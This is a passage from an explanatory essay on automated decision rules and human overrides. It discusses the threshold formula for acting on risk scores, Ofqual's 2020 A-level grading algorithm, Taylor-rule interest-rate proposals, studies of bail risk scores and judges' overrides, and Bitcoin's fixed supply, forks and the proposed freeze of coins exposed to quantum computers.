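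A yes-or-no output doesn't distinguish a claim that narrowly avoided a fraud flag from one that came nowhere near it, and asking a language model a yes-or-no question loses the same kind of information. A ranking shows which claims are riskier but not how risky they are, so some claim tops the list even in a month without fraud.

A recommendation can become an automatic action without any change to the software, as happened at the Dutch student grants office once officials routinely accepted the computer's proposals. A number can have the same effect if everyone who receives it responds in the same way. This issue has reached a European court in a case about credit scores.

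### Interest rates as numbers, ranges, paths and steps

Suppose the Taylor rule gives 4.4 percent and the current interest rate is 3.6 percent. If the rule's result is binding, the rate rises by 0.8 percentage points at once, and a firm with a $1 million loan whose interest rate follows it pays $8,000 more a year. The committee has nothing to decide until someone proposes changing the rule.

The system could instead give a range, such as 4.15 to 4.65 percent, and let the committee pick a rate within it. The committee's choice could then change the interest on the same loan by up to $5,000 a year. Whoever set the width of the range would decide how much the committee's judgement could matter.

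A path also sets out future rates, for example 3.85 percent now, 4.1 at the next meeting and 4.35 at the one after. This gives borrowers time to prepare, but the data may change. If inflation drops from 3 to 2.5 percent before the second meeting, the rule gives 3.65 percent while the path still has 4.1. Someone has to decide in advance whether the path is a promise or a forecast. If the bank may abandon it at any meeting, it faces the temptation Kydland and Prescott described.

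Finally, people can limit the system to steps of a fixed size. With half-point steps, as in Wang and colleagues' program, a rate of 3.6 percent could reach 4.1 or 4.6 but never 4.4. Quarter-point steps would get closer, reaching 4.35 after three meetings. Small steps protect borrowers from sudden jumps, but they also make a badly mistaken rate slow to correct. At one quarter-point step per meeting, the Federal Reserve would have needed six to eleven meetings, or up to 16 months, to reach the rates that the Atlanta Fed's default rules gave in September 2026.

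The designer of a stepped system also has to choose how large the gap must be before the rate moves. Most systems that turn a score into an action need such a cut-off.

### Turning a score into an action

Suppose the fraud model gives a claim a probability p of being fraudulent, and the agency must either investigate the claim or pay it. Investigating an honest claimant is a false alarm, which does harm F. Paying a fraudulent claim is a miss, which does harm M. On average:

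cost of investigating = (1 − p) × F

cost of paying = p × M

Investigating is the better choice when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides turns this into F < p × (F + M), so the agency should investigate when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 percent. If the false alarm is four times as bad, perhaps because an investigation stops a family's payments for months, it is 80 percent.

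For example, a model might review 100 claims and accurately estimate the chance of fraud as 60 percent for each of ten claims, 30 percent for each of 30 others, and 5 percent for each of the remaining 60.

| Threshold | Claims investigated | False alarms | Misses | Total harm if a miss counts 4 | Total harm if a miss counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 | 4 | 12 | 52 | 16 |
| 20 percent | 40 | 25 | 3 | 37 | 28 |

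The lower threshold is better in one column and worse in the other, even though the model and the claims are the same. It also catches nine more frauds and puts 21 more honest people under investigation. Data on fraud cannot settle whether catching those frauds justifies investigating those people. A judge who reads a bail risk score faces the same kind of question about jailing people who would have done no harm.

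Designers often pick a threshold without naming a ratio, but under the formula every threshold implies one. An agency that chooses 50 percent because it sounds neutral in effect treats accusing an honest claimant as exactly as bad as paying a dishonest one. If it uses the same threshold for everyone, it also assumes that a false alarm harms everyone equally, although a stopped payment hurts a family without savings far more.

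Budgets can set the threshold too. If the agency can staff only 20 investigations, it will examine the ten claims at 60 percent and ten of the 30 claims at 30 percent. The other 20 go uninvestigated because the agency lacks the budget, regardless of how harmful anyone thinks fraud is.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In England, 18-year-olds usually take A-level exams in three subjects. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Universities offer places on condition that applicants get certain grades, so a student can lose a place by getting one grade lower.

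On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award grades. On 31 March he directed it to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes what it did next.

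For every student in every subject, schools submitted an estimate of the grade the student would most likely have got and the student's rank among classmates. The estimates were generous, with 37.7 percent of A-level entries put at A or above, compared with 25.2 percent in the 2019 results. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Earlier research suggested that teachers are much better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so for most classes Ofqual used the ranks and not the teachers' grades.

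#### Which mistake is worse

Some students were bound to get the wrong grade, and the threshold formula bases the choice of grade on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a student has a 30 percent chance of deserving an A and otherwise deserves a B. If a grade that is too low does four times as much harm as one that is too high, the student should get the A.

Jon Coles, who ran the school group United Learning, made this argument to Ofqual in April, without the formula, in *Awarding grades at GCSE and A level* (Coles, 2020). He wrote that a student with an unfairly low grade might lose a university place, while an unfairly high grade would do little harm to anyone else. He also pointed out that if the national share of each grade is fixed, every grade that is too high must be offset by one that is too low. He proposed letting national results rise somewhat.

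Ofqual agreed that grades that were too low would have far more serious consequences than grades that were too high. But it thought generous grades would be unfair to students from the years before and after, who would compete for the same places and jobs. Generous grades would also make it harder for universities to choose between applicants. Given these concerns and the minister's direction, Ofqual decided to keep national results broadly in line with earlier years and to favour students in smaller choices.

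#### A class of 35

Ofqual's own example is a class of 35 students. Over the previous three years, 89 students at the school had taken the subject, and 38 of them, or 42.7 percent, had got a B or better. Ofqual then compared the two groups' results in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16. Going by the national pattern, 38.3 percent of the earlier students and 43.7 percent of the new ones should get a B or better, so the new class looked stronger. Only 31 of the 35 had usable GCSE records, so the formula counted 0.89 of the difference:

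B or better = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 percent

This comes to 16.6 students, which rounds to 17. The same calculation gave the number of students for each of the other grades, and the teachers' ranking determined which students got which grade.

| Grade | A* | A | B | C | D | E | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranks | 1–3 | 4–8 | 9–17 | 18–28 | 29–32 | 33–34 | 35 |

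Before the final adjustment, the student ranked 35th had a failing grade, largely because four of the 89 earlier students had failed. The grade the teachers had suggested for this student had no effect. Ofqual then moved the national grade boundaries so that each subject's results matched its national prediction, which could raise or lower the grades of students near a boundary.

Strong students at schools with weak results had the opposite problem. Suppose none of a school's 90 earlier students got an A*, and this year's 30 students looked one percentage point more likely to get one. The formula would then allow at most a third of an A*, which rounds to none, however good the best student was.

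Real results vary much more than this. Coles cited figures for A-level maths in 2018 and 2019, in which the change in a school's share of A grades had a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points, or about four students in a class of 30. When Ofqual tried its method on GCSE English results from 2019, the results it produced for schools changed less from year to year than the real ones had. This reassured Ofqual because it suggested that the method would not widen gaps between social groups, but it also meant that the method missed some real improvements and declines.

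#### What Ofqual tested and rejected

The simplest alternative was to lower all the teachers' grades by the same amount. Ofqual rejected this because students with the most generous teachers would have kept their advantage. Ofqual could also have predicted each student's grade from that student's earlier exams, but it considered the correlation between GCSE and A-level results, about 0.57 to 0.71, too weak for judging individuals. The predictions would also have overridden the teachers' rankings.

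Ofqual therefore predicted results school by school. Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 models by using earlier data to predict the 2019 grades. The chosen model was among the most accurate, and the four exam boards could run it consistently more easily than the regression models, some of which failed to produce a solution. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, it put more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects.

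That is less impressive than it sounds, since a university place can depend on one grade. The tests also ranked students by their real exam marks, because no teachers' rankings existed for 2019. Any mistakes teachers made in ranking students in 2020 would have added to the errors Ofqual measured.

Ofqual also considered giving higher grades to schools whose results had been improving, but found that improvement rarely lasts. Only 0.8 percent of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. It also considered accepting a school's grades unless statistics gave a reason to doubt them, but thought this would not correct for some schools grading more generously than others. Coles objected that Ofqual was not looking at any student's work, so statistics were the only evidence it could have against a school's grades.

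#### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size by combining this year's entries with past ones:

effective size = 1 / (0.5 / students this year + 0.5 / past students)

Ofqual used the teachers' grades when a class's effective size was below 5, only the formula when it was above 15, and a mixture of the two in between. A class of 8 with 24 past students has an effective size of 12, so the teachers' grades got a weight of 30 percent. In a school that enters the same number of students every year, classes of up to three got the teachers' grades, classes of four to nine got a mixture, and classes of ten or more got the formula's grades alone.

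Ofqual compared three pairs of cut-offs, assuming that teachers would put 30 percent of students one grade too high.

| Cut-offs | Rise in the share of A grades or better (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.43 |
| 5 and 15 | 0.89 |
| 10 and 20 | 1.51 |

It chose the middle pair as a compromise between unreliable statistics and higher national results. It could have cancelled out the rise by lowering grades in large classes, but considered that unfair to the students in them. Subjects with many small classes gained most. In Latin, the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in maths.

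#### Results day and the reversal

When students received their A-level results on 13 August, 39.1 percent of grades, about 280,000, were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted. About 25,000 of these were lower by two grades or more. Only 2.2 percent of all grades were higher. National results still rose, with 27.6 percent of grades at A or above, but the rise differed between types of school.

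| Type of school | A or above, 2019 (percent) | A or above, 2020 (percent) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

The exception for small classes probably explains much of this, because fee-paying schools tend to have smaller classes and colleges larger ones. The fee-paying schools' advantage was concentrated in the top grades. At C or above, comprehensives gained 2.5 points and fee-paying schools 2.3, while colleges again gained only 0.3. Ofqual noted that such differences also occur in ordinary years, and it found no sign of bias against any social group. Its analysis compared group averages, so it can't show whether the method treated a particular student fairly.

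The government reversed its policy four days after results day, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). Students would receive the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows. At least 37.7 percent of A-level grades were therefore A or above. Although the data and the teachers' judgements had not changed, ministers went from insisting on stable national results to accepting a very large rise so that no student would get less than the teacher's grade.

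#### Blaming the algorithm

Dickens (2020) reports that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the method a "mutant algorithm". Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the regulator's first choice had been to hold exams with students sitting apart, and that Williamson had decided on calculated grades without consulting Ofqual. Ofqual (2020) apologised for the distress it had caused. Taylor also argued that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, according to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* (2020).

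He was largely right about the number of lowered grades. Teachers had put the share of students at A or above 12.5 percentage points higher than in 2019, so any method that held national results steady had to lower many grades. A better method could only have changed which students lost out. Williamson's direction of 31 March, issued before Ofqual had chosen a model, contributed most to the 280,000 lowered grades.

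But Ofqual was responsible for how it carried out that direction. Robert Halfon (2020), who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, pointed out that Taylor had confirmed Ofqual had the final say over the algorithm. In July the committee had asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could examine it, but Ofqual waited until results day. The committee also found that Ofqual had known the method would cause problems for strong students at historically weak schools, according to The Independent's *Ofqual 'chose to carry on' despite concerns over exam results algorithm* (2020).

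The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, said a week before results day that it had been raising concerns since Ofqual's first consultations (*RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK*). The day after the results, its president and a vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), asked the official statistics watchdog to review the models and how the regulators had developed them. They did not ask it to re-examine individual grades. The society also complained that Ofqual's confidentiality agreement would have stopped its members from commenting on the chosen model. Taylor replied that Ofqual had not prevented experts from commenting and that its approach was "normal and entirely ethical" (Research Live, *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*, 2020).

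Whatever the agreement allowed, students and schools could not examine the full method before it produced their grades. If Ofqual had published the example of the class of 35 in July, a teacher could have seen that somebody had to come last and would probably fail, and objected while there was still time to change the rule.

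## Deciding when a person may overrule the system

An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system prescribes. Without overrides, nobody can deal with cases the designers did not foresee, such as a driver whom a speeding program fines for rushing an injured child to hospital. But if any officer may cancel any fine for any reason, case discretion returns, and the outcome again depends on who handles the file. Most designers allow overrides but limit who may make them, on what grounds, or with how much paperwork.

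Even well-meant overrides can do harm. Suppose a system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 950 right. An official who overrules it in 100 cases and corrects 30 of its 50 mistakes also reverses 70 correct decisions, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 90. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them correct a mistake. If the mistakes the official corrects are four times as harmful as the ones the official introduces, overrides help when more than one in five corrects a mistake.

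### A rule with an exit

In 2015 and 2017 the US House of Representatives passed bills that would have required the Federal Reserve to adopt a policy rule but allowed it to depart from that rule. The first was the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act. The second, the Financial CHOICE Act, was a larger bill to loosen bank regulation and included almost the same provision. Within 48 hours of each meeting, the FOMC would have had to send Congress a "directive policy rule", a formula showing how it would adjust its interest rate as the data changed. The committee could have chosen the formula, but would have had to explain how it differed from the bill's reference rule, Taylor's 1993 formula with its neutral rate of 2 percent.

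The committee could depart from its own rule if it decided that "changing market conditions" made the rule impossible or unwise to follow. It would then have 48 hours to send Congress an explanation and an updated rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would check whether the committee had met these requirements. If the GAO found that it had not, the responsible congressional committees could summon the Fed's chair to testify and ask the GAO to audit the conduct of monetary policy, which US law otherwise bars it from auditing.

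Taylor supported the idea because the Fed, not Congress, would choose the rule. He cited as a precedent a law that required the Fed, until 2000, to report its planned ranges for money growth to Congress, and he wanted a similar requirement for interest rates. Yellen, who had already called committing to a mathematical rule a grave mistake, thought such a rule would have made the recovery from the 2008 crisis much worse. In a 2015 letter to House leaders, she also objected that the GAO's reviews would let politicians second-guess each decision as the committee made it.

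That year Eric Beinhocker and David Hendry of Oxford University argued in the Bangor Daily News that the bill's sponsors wanted to replace the committee with a fixed mechanical rule. They objected that the economy's structure changes, that some inputs are unknowable, and that the Taylor rule ignores dangers such as the subprime mortgage lending of the 2000s. These are good reasons not to automate interest rates, but the bill would not have automated them. The committee would still have voted, and the bill let it depart from the rule on such broad grounds that it could have done so at almost any meeting.

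The committee might rarely have needed to depart from its rule, because the bill did not rule out a heavily smoothed formula that would stay close to the committee's last rate. The threat of an audit was the part most likely to change behaviour, since a committee that feared one might follow its rule for too long. The Senate never voted on either bill.

### The Taylor rule in 2020

The pandemic recession shows why people need a way to overrule a policy rule. On 3 and 15 March 2020, as businesses began to close, the FOMC cut its rate in two emergency steps from just above 1.5 percent to nearly zero. The newest unemployment figure, for February, was 3.5 percent, and core inflation was about 1.6 percent. Policymakers at the time put the neutral rate at about 0.5 percent and long-run unemployment at about 4.1 percent. With these inputs, the Fed's version of the Taylor rule gives 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.2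 + 0.6, or 2.5 percent. A system that followed it would have raised the rate as the economy was shutting down.

In the second quarter, unemployment averaged about 13 percent and core inflation was about 1 percent. The same formula then gives 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 8.9, or −7.9 percent, and the balanced-approach rule gives −16.8 percent. No central bank can set rates that low, because people would withdraw their money and hold cash.

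The designers of an automatic system could foresee the second problem and write an exception for it, as the adjusted Taylor rule does. An exception for March is much harder to write, because the data did not yet reflect an event that everybody could see on the news. The system would have needed an instruction to ignore its inputs, and a person to decide when that instruction applied. The Fed also bought government bonds on a vast scale that spring to keep markets working, which an interest-rate formula cannot prescribe.

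The House bills let the committee act first and explain within two days, which would have worked in March 2020, when a clause requiring prior approval might not have. The drawback of acting first is that the public learns only afterwards whether the reason was a good one. A bank that may leave its rule whenever it sees a reason also faces again the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. The public can check a narrower trigger, such as a result below zero, but that trigger would have come too late in 2020.

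In its July 2026 report, the Federal Reserve wrote that practical considerations make it "undesirable, at present" for the FOMC to adhere strictly to any single rule. It accepts much of the case for rules, noting that in many economic models policy works well when it responds predictably to conditions. But it objects that simple rules respond to only a few variables, some of which are uncertain estimates. The words "at present" leave open the possibility that the Fed will change its position, and it says its new task forces will consider related matters.

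### Kentucky's risk scores

Researchers can compare thousands of bail decisions but few interest rate decisions. In American courts, judges can usually overrule the bail algorithm. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must first put up money. *Who decides?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed (McKay, 2025), describes the case of Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018.

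Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants since 1976. The version that took effect in March 2011 had 12 questions, each worth up to 7 points. A defendant got 2 points for having no verified local address, 1 for having no verified means of support, 1 for facing a serious felony charge, 7 for having another case pending, and 2 for earlier misdemeanour convictions. A defendant with all five scored 13, the highest score in the moderate band. Having once missed a court date for a traffic offence raised the score to 14, which counted as high risk. Judges saw the band but not the score.

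In the months before June 2011, 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate risk, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. The state legislature then passed a law that required judges to consider the risk level. The law recommended no money bail for low and moderate scores and made no recommendation for high ones. Judges could still overrule the recommendation.

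#### A gain that faded

A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Judges "were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept. The score sheet's recommendation for a given band had not changed, so judges had largely undone the policy by overriding the recommendations.

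Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, isolated the effect of the recommendation. Judges had risk levels calculated the same way before and after June 2011, so if they used the algorithm only for its predictions, adding a recommendation should have changed nothing. Under the law, cases below the cut-off of 14 received a lenient recommendation and cases above it did not. Albright compared cases just below and just above the cut-off, before and after the law, and found that lenient decisions rose by about 40 percent in those just below it.

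Part of that rise could come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them look. Albright estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases, and adjusted the result for the rest. After that adjustment, the recommendation alone still raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in the borderline cases. Among people with minor charges and no risk factors, where a judge learns little from a "low" rating, the rise was about 15 percentage points.

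Albright favours blame as the explanation. A judge's mistake is visible when someone they release commits a violent crime, but not when they jail someone who would have done no harm. A judge who follows a recommendation to release can share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. Judges could overrule the system both before and after 2011, but the law changed how much blame they risked by being lenient. This explanation fits the data, but the study did not measure what judges were thinking.

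#### Unequal use of the same recommendation

The recommendation was identical for everyone with a given score, but an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), found that Black defendants benefited less from it than white defendants with the same scores, which widened the gap between the two groups. Most of this came from differences between judges. Those who handled more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation, perhaps because they felt it gave them less political cover where they worked. A statewide rule meant to make bail more uniform therefore produced a new difference, because individual judges still decided whether to follow it.

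Taking judges out of the decision has a much larger effect. Albright (2025) also studied Administrative Release, a programme under which court staff release people arrested for minor offences on standard terms, without waiting for a judge. Release without money bail rose by 50 percentage points among those eligible, to more than three times the earlier rate. This figure and the 13 points for advisory rules concern different defendants, so they don't give a clean comparison of binding and advisory rules, but the difference in defendants alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

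### How judges do against the score

The fading effect in Kentucky might reflect good judgment if judges override for good reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether they do, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They overruled 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

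A judge may overrule the score only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is a difference of values, not a mistake. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, for example, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. The researchers then compare the share of each group that misses court or is arrested again. If the judge's share is lower, her overrides improved on the algorithm's choices.

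Nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges. The court's rota assigned cases almost at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others fewer. The researchers traced how the misconduct rate changed as the release rate approached 100 percent, and used this to estimate the rate if judges had released everyone below that score.

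On average, the defendants judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than those the algorithm would have released. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were fairer. The results were similar for individual kinds of misconduct and for individual race and age groups.

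#### What the better judges did

The two groups of judges overruled the score about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They had similar politics and years of experience, although the weaker judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they cared about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warning signs in the report that predicted a lot.

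After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was accused of a serious violent crime, weaker judges became less willing to release unrelated defendants, while good judges went on as before. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the weaker judges' release rates were about 12 percentage points lower two work periods later.

A court could not easily limit overrides to the good judges, because the estimates for single judges were too imprecise to identify the 10 percent reliably, even after more than three years of cases. The setting may also have kept judges from doing as well as they could. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, without asking the defendant any questions, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. A judge who spent an hour with a defendant might learn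 more of what the score leaves out.

#### Newer evidence

The newest research gives weaker support for removing the override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review it in *Man and Machine* and find that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They describe the first randomised trial in this field, in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, in some of the 1,891 cases but not in others. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time but made about as many mistakes in predicting reoffending as judges who did not.

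*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that the tool in that trial did badly on its own. Where it disagreed with the judge, it tended to be harsher, recommending cash bail for people whom judges would have released on a signature. It also had a higher rate of false alarms than the judges. A binding score would probably have improved decisions in the mid-Atlantic city, but in the trial it would have sent more people to jail for no gain in safety. The case for an override depends on how good the system is, and a place that adopts a tool from elsewhere may not know how good it is.

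Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where the influence of the risk tool weakened over time, as it did in Kentucky. They take this as evidence against the fear that judges will come to obey the machine. It also means that a short trial of an advisory system, say six months, could show an effect that fades once the system is no longer new.

### Can people do the checking?

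Governments often rely on a human override to make an algorithm acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. Nearly all assume that people can spot and correct bad results, but Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this.

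Some people trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Police officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining the algorithm to its users can make the bias worse, because some people then trust its wrong answers more. Other people overrule the system too often, and usually in the wrong cases, as most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did. Overseeing a system is also hard because an agency typically buys one that predicts better than the staff who must then detect its errors.

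Green also objects that oversight makes weak systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that the score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have examined whether it was good enough. Green would require agencies to show publicly, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. Elected bodies or the public would then have to approve it.

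This is a strong argument against using an override as a substitute for testing, but a weaker one against overrides in general, because there is evidence that some people use them well. Green notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of the errors made by a tool that scored reports of neglect and abuse.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests when people can improve on an algorithm. It studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For most magistrates, a short decision tree using facts such as age and earlier warrants reproduced the great majority of rulings. But between 2 and 33 percent of each magistrate's decisions fitted none of the good models. The researchers read the records of a sample of these and found a reason every time: a data-entry error, a charge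 in another county, or a detail from the hearing that the data did not include. In such cases, an official who can see the file should be able to make a better decision than a formula that lacks this information.

In the same study, a magistrate treated similar cases alike 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates gave the same ruling on similar cases only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. An unlimited override would therefore make outcomes depend heavily on which magistrate hears the case. Limiting overrides to errors in the record and facts missing from it would keep most of the benefit and remove much of this inconsistency. A supervisor could also check the override, because the official would have to name the missing fact.

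Requiring a supervisor's approval does not guarantee a balance between harsh and lenient departures from the score. In the mid-Atlantic city, court officers who prepared the risk reports could recommend a departure with a supervisor's consent. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, and nearly all of these recommendations were to detain. One would expect this bias if officers fear the mistakes that everyone can see. An agency could correct for it by requiring a fuller explanation for harsh departures than for lenient ones, or by reviewing a sample of both.

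In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistants of different quality. Those with a worse assistant learned to work with it better and improved their own performance, with more experienced recruiters accounting for most of the gain. The result suggests that an official who almost never finds an error will stop looking for one. Green reports more practical ways to keep people thinking than giving them a worse tool, such as having them record their own decision before they see the algorithm's.

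None of these methods carries over easily to interest rates. Researchers could measure the judges' overrides because 62 judges decided almost 38,000 similar, randomly assigned cases. The FOMC makes only about eight decisions a year, all for one economy. Critics can only compare the committee's explanation with the data it had at the time, which statisticians may later revise.

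## Changing the rule later: money issued by software

The FOMC could drop the Taylor rule at any time, because its members decide whether to follow it. The designers of some cryptocurrencies tried to do without such a committee. Their software fixes how many new coins appear and who gets them, and nobody has the job of approving exceptions. But the software works only as long as people run it, and they can install a different version.

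### Blocks, nodes and forks

A blockchain is a record of transactions, grouped into ordered blocks. Thousands of computers, called nodes, each keep a copy. Each node checks every new block against the rules in its own software and ignores any block that breaks them. On Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, miners compete to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects newly created coins.

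If some people change their rules and others don't, their nodes may accept different blocks, and the record splits into two branches with a shared past, which is called a fork. Someone who owned 10 coins before the split owns 10 on each branch, and people choose which branch to use.

Tightening a rule is easier than loosening it. In a soft fork, most miners begin to reject blocks that the old software allowed, and nodes running the old software still accept everything those miners produce. In a hard fork, miners begin to produce blocks that the old software forbids. Old nodes ignore those blocks, so everyone who wants the new rule has to switch software.

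### Bitcoin's 21 million coins

Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, launched it in January 2009 with a reward of 50 coins per block. The reward halves every 210,000 blocks, which takes about four years at one block every ten minutes. The total is therefore:

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 210,000 × 50 × 2 = 21 million

The reward has been 3.125 coins per block since April 2024, which comes to about 450 coins a day. Roughly 20 million coins now exist. Like Friedman's fixed rule for money growth, the schedule does not change with the state of the economy.

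#### The 184 billion extra coins

On 15 August 2010 somebody got around Bitcoin's cap. The largest amount the software could store was about 92 billion coins, and one transaction paid out two amounts just below that. When the software added them together, the total exceeded the maximum and came out as a small negative number. It therefore passed the software's check that a transaction pays out no more than it takes in. The transaction created about 184 billion coins, nearly 50,000 times as many as existed.

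Developers noticed the bad block within hours and published corrected software the same day. Miners who installed it ignored that block and started a new branch from the one before it, while others kept extending the old branch. Nodes follow the valid branch with the most computing work behind it, and the corrected branch overtook the other the next day. The 184 billion coins disappeared, along with the rewards miners had earned on the abandoned branch.

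The software had followed its instructions, so anyone who thought the code was the rule should have accepted the new coins. The people running Bitcoin instead decided that the rule was what they had meant the code to do. They agreed quickly because there were few of them and a coin was worth less than ten cents.

In September 2018 developers found another bug that would have let a miner create extra coins, and they fixed it before anyone used it. A handful of people had to decide for everyone how much to disclose. At first they told the public only that the bug could crash nodes, a less serious effect, so that miners would update before an attacker worked out the rest.

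#### What raising the cap would take

Suppose a group of Bitcoin miners wanted to keep the reward at 3.125 coins permanently. They could easily change the code, but the first block that paid 3.125 coins after the next halving, due in 2028, would break the old rule, and every node running the old software would reject it. The miners could continue on their own branch, but they could sell its coins only to people who had switched to it. They would need exchanges, wallet companies and above all existing owners to switch, and the change would dilute those owners' coins.

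A dispute in 2017 suggests that miners cannot force such a change. Companies and miners with more than 80 percent of Bitcoin's computing power agreed to double the maximum amount of data in a block. Many people who ran nodes refused to install the new software, and the organisers gave up that November. Another group that wanted larger blocks had already split off in August to form Bitcoin Cash. Both branches kept the 21 million cap, so the dispute did not test whether the cap could be changed.

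#### Coins that a quantum computer could steal

The latest dispute is about who will be able to spend the coins, not about the cap. Owners spend bitcoin by signing with a secret key. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the secret key from the matching public key, which some older types of address reveal. About 34 percent of all bitcoin is exposed this way, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Developers Propose BIP-361 to Freeze Quantum-Vulnerable Legacy Addresses*.

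In 2026 the developer Jameson Lopp and five others proposed forcing owners to move their coins out of the vulnerable addresses. In the first phase, nobody would be able to send coins to those addresses. Two years later the network would stop accepting the old signatures, which would freeze any coins still there. A possible third phase would let owners who missed the deadline recover their money. BTC-ECHO's *Werden deine Bitcoin eingefroren* reports that the frozen coins would probably include the 1.1 million that people attribute to Nakamoto, worth about $81 billion at the time.

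Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns more bitcoin than any other company, expects little harm from a freeze because he thinks only the dead and people who have lost their keys would fail to move their coins. Christopher Bendiksen of the asset manager CoinShares told BTC-ECHO that nobody may take other people's coins just because they seem at risk, and that once developers began changing property rights, it would be hard to stop.

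Leaving the rules alone is also a choice, because the coins would then go to whoever first built a quantum computer capable of taking them. A freeze would tighten the rules and so need only a soft fork, which makes locking up a third of Bitcoin's coins technically easier than creating one extra coin. The matter is unsettled. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Post-Quantum Proposal Could Arrive in 2027, Blockstream Researcher Says* (2026) reports that Jonas Nick, a researcher at the Bitcoin company Blockstream, expects a concrete proposal for quantum-safe signatures in 2027.

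### Ethereum's changing supply

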